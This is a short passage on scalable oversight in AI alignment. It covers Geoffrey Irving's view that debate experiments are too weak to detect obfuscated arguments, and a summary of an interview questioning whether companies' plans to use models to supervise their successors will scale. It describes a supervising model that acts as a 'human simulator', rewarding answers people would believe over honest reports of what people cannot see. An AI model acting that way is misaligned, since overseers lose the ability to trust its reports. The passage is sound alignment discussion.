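Experiments so far provide little evidence on whether these conditions can be met. In a forum comment, Irving writes that experiments on scalable oversight since the original debate paper have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He hopes for more trials with human participants and for datasets designed to test for the problem directly. A method could therefore do well in existing experiments and still fail on obfuscated arguments.

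*Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before*, a summary of an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, describes the major AI companies' plans as plausible but finds little evidence that they will scale to superintelligence. The plans include using increasingly capable models to help supervise and train their successors. If one of the supervising models were a human simulator, it would reward its successor for answers that people would believe, so the successor would have no more incentive than its supervisor to report what people can't see.
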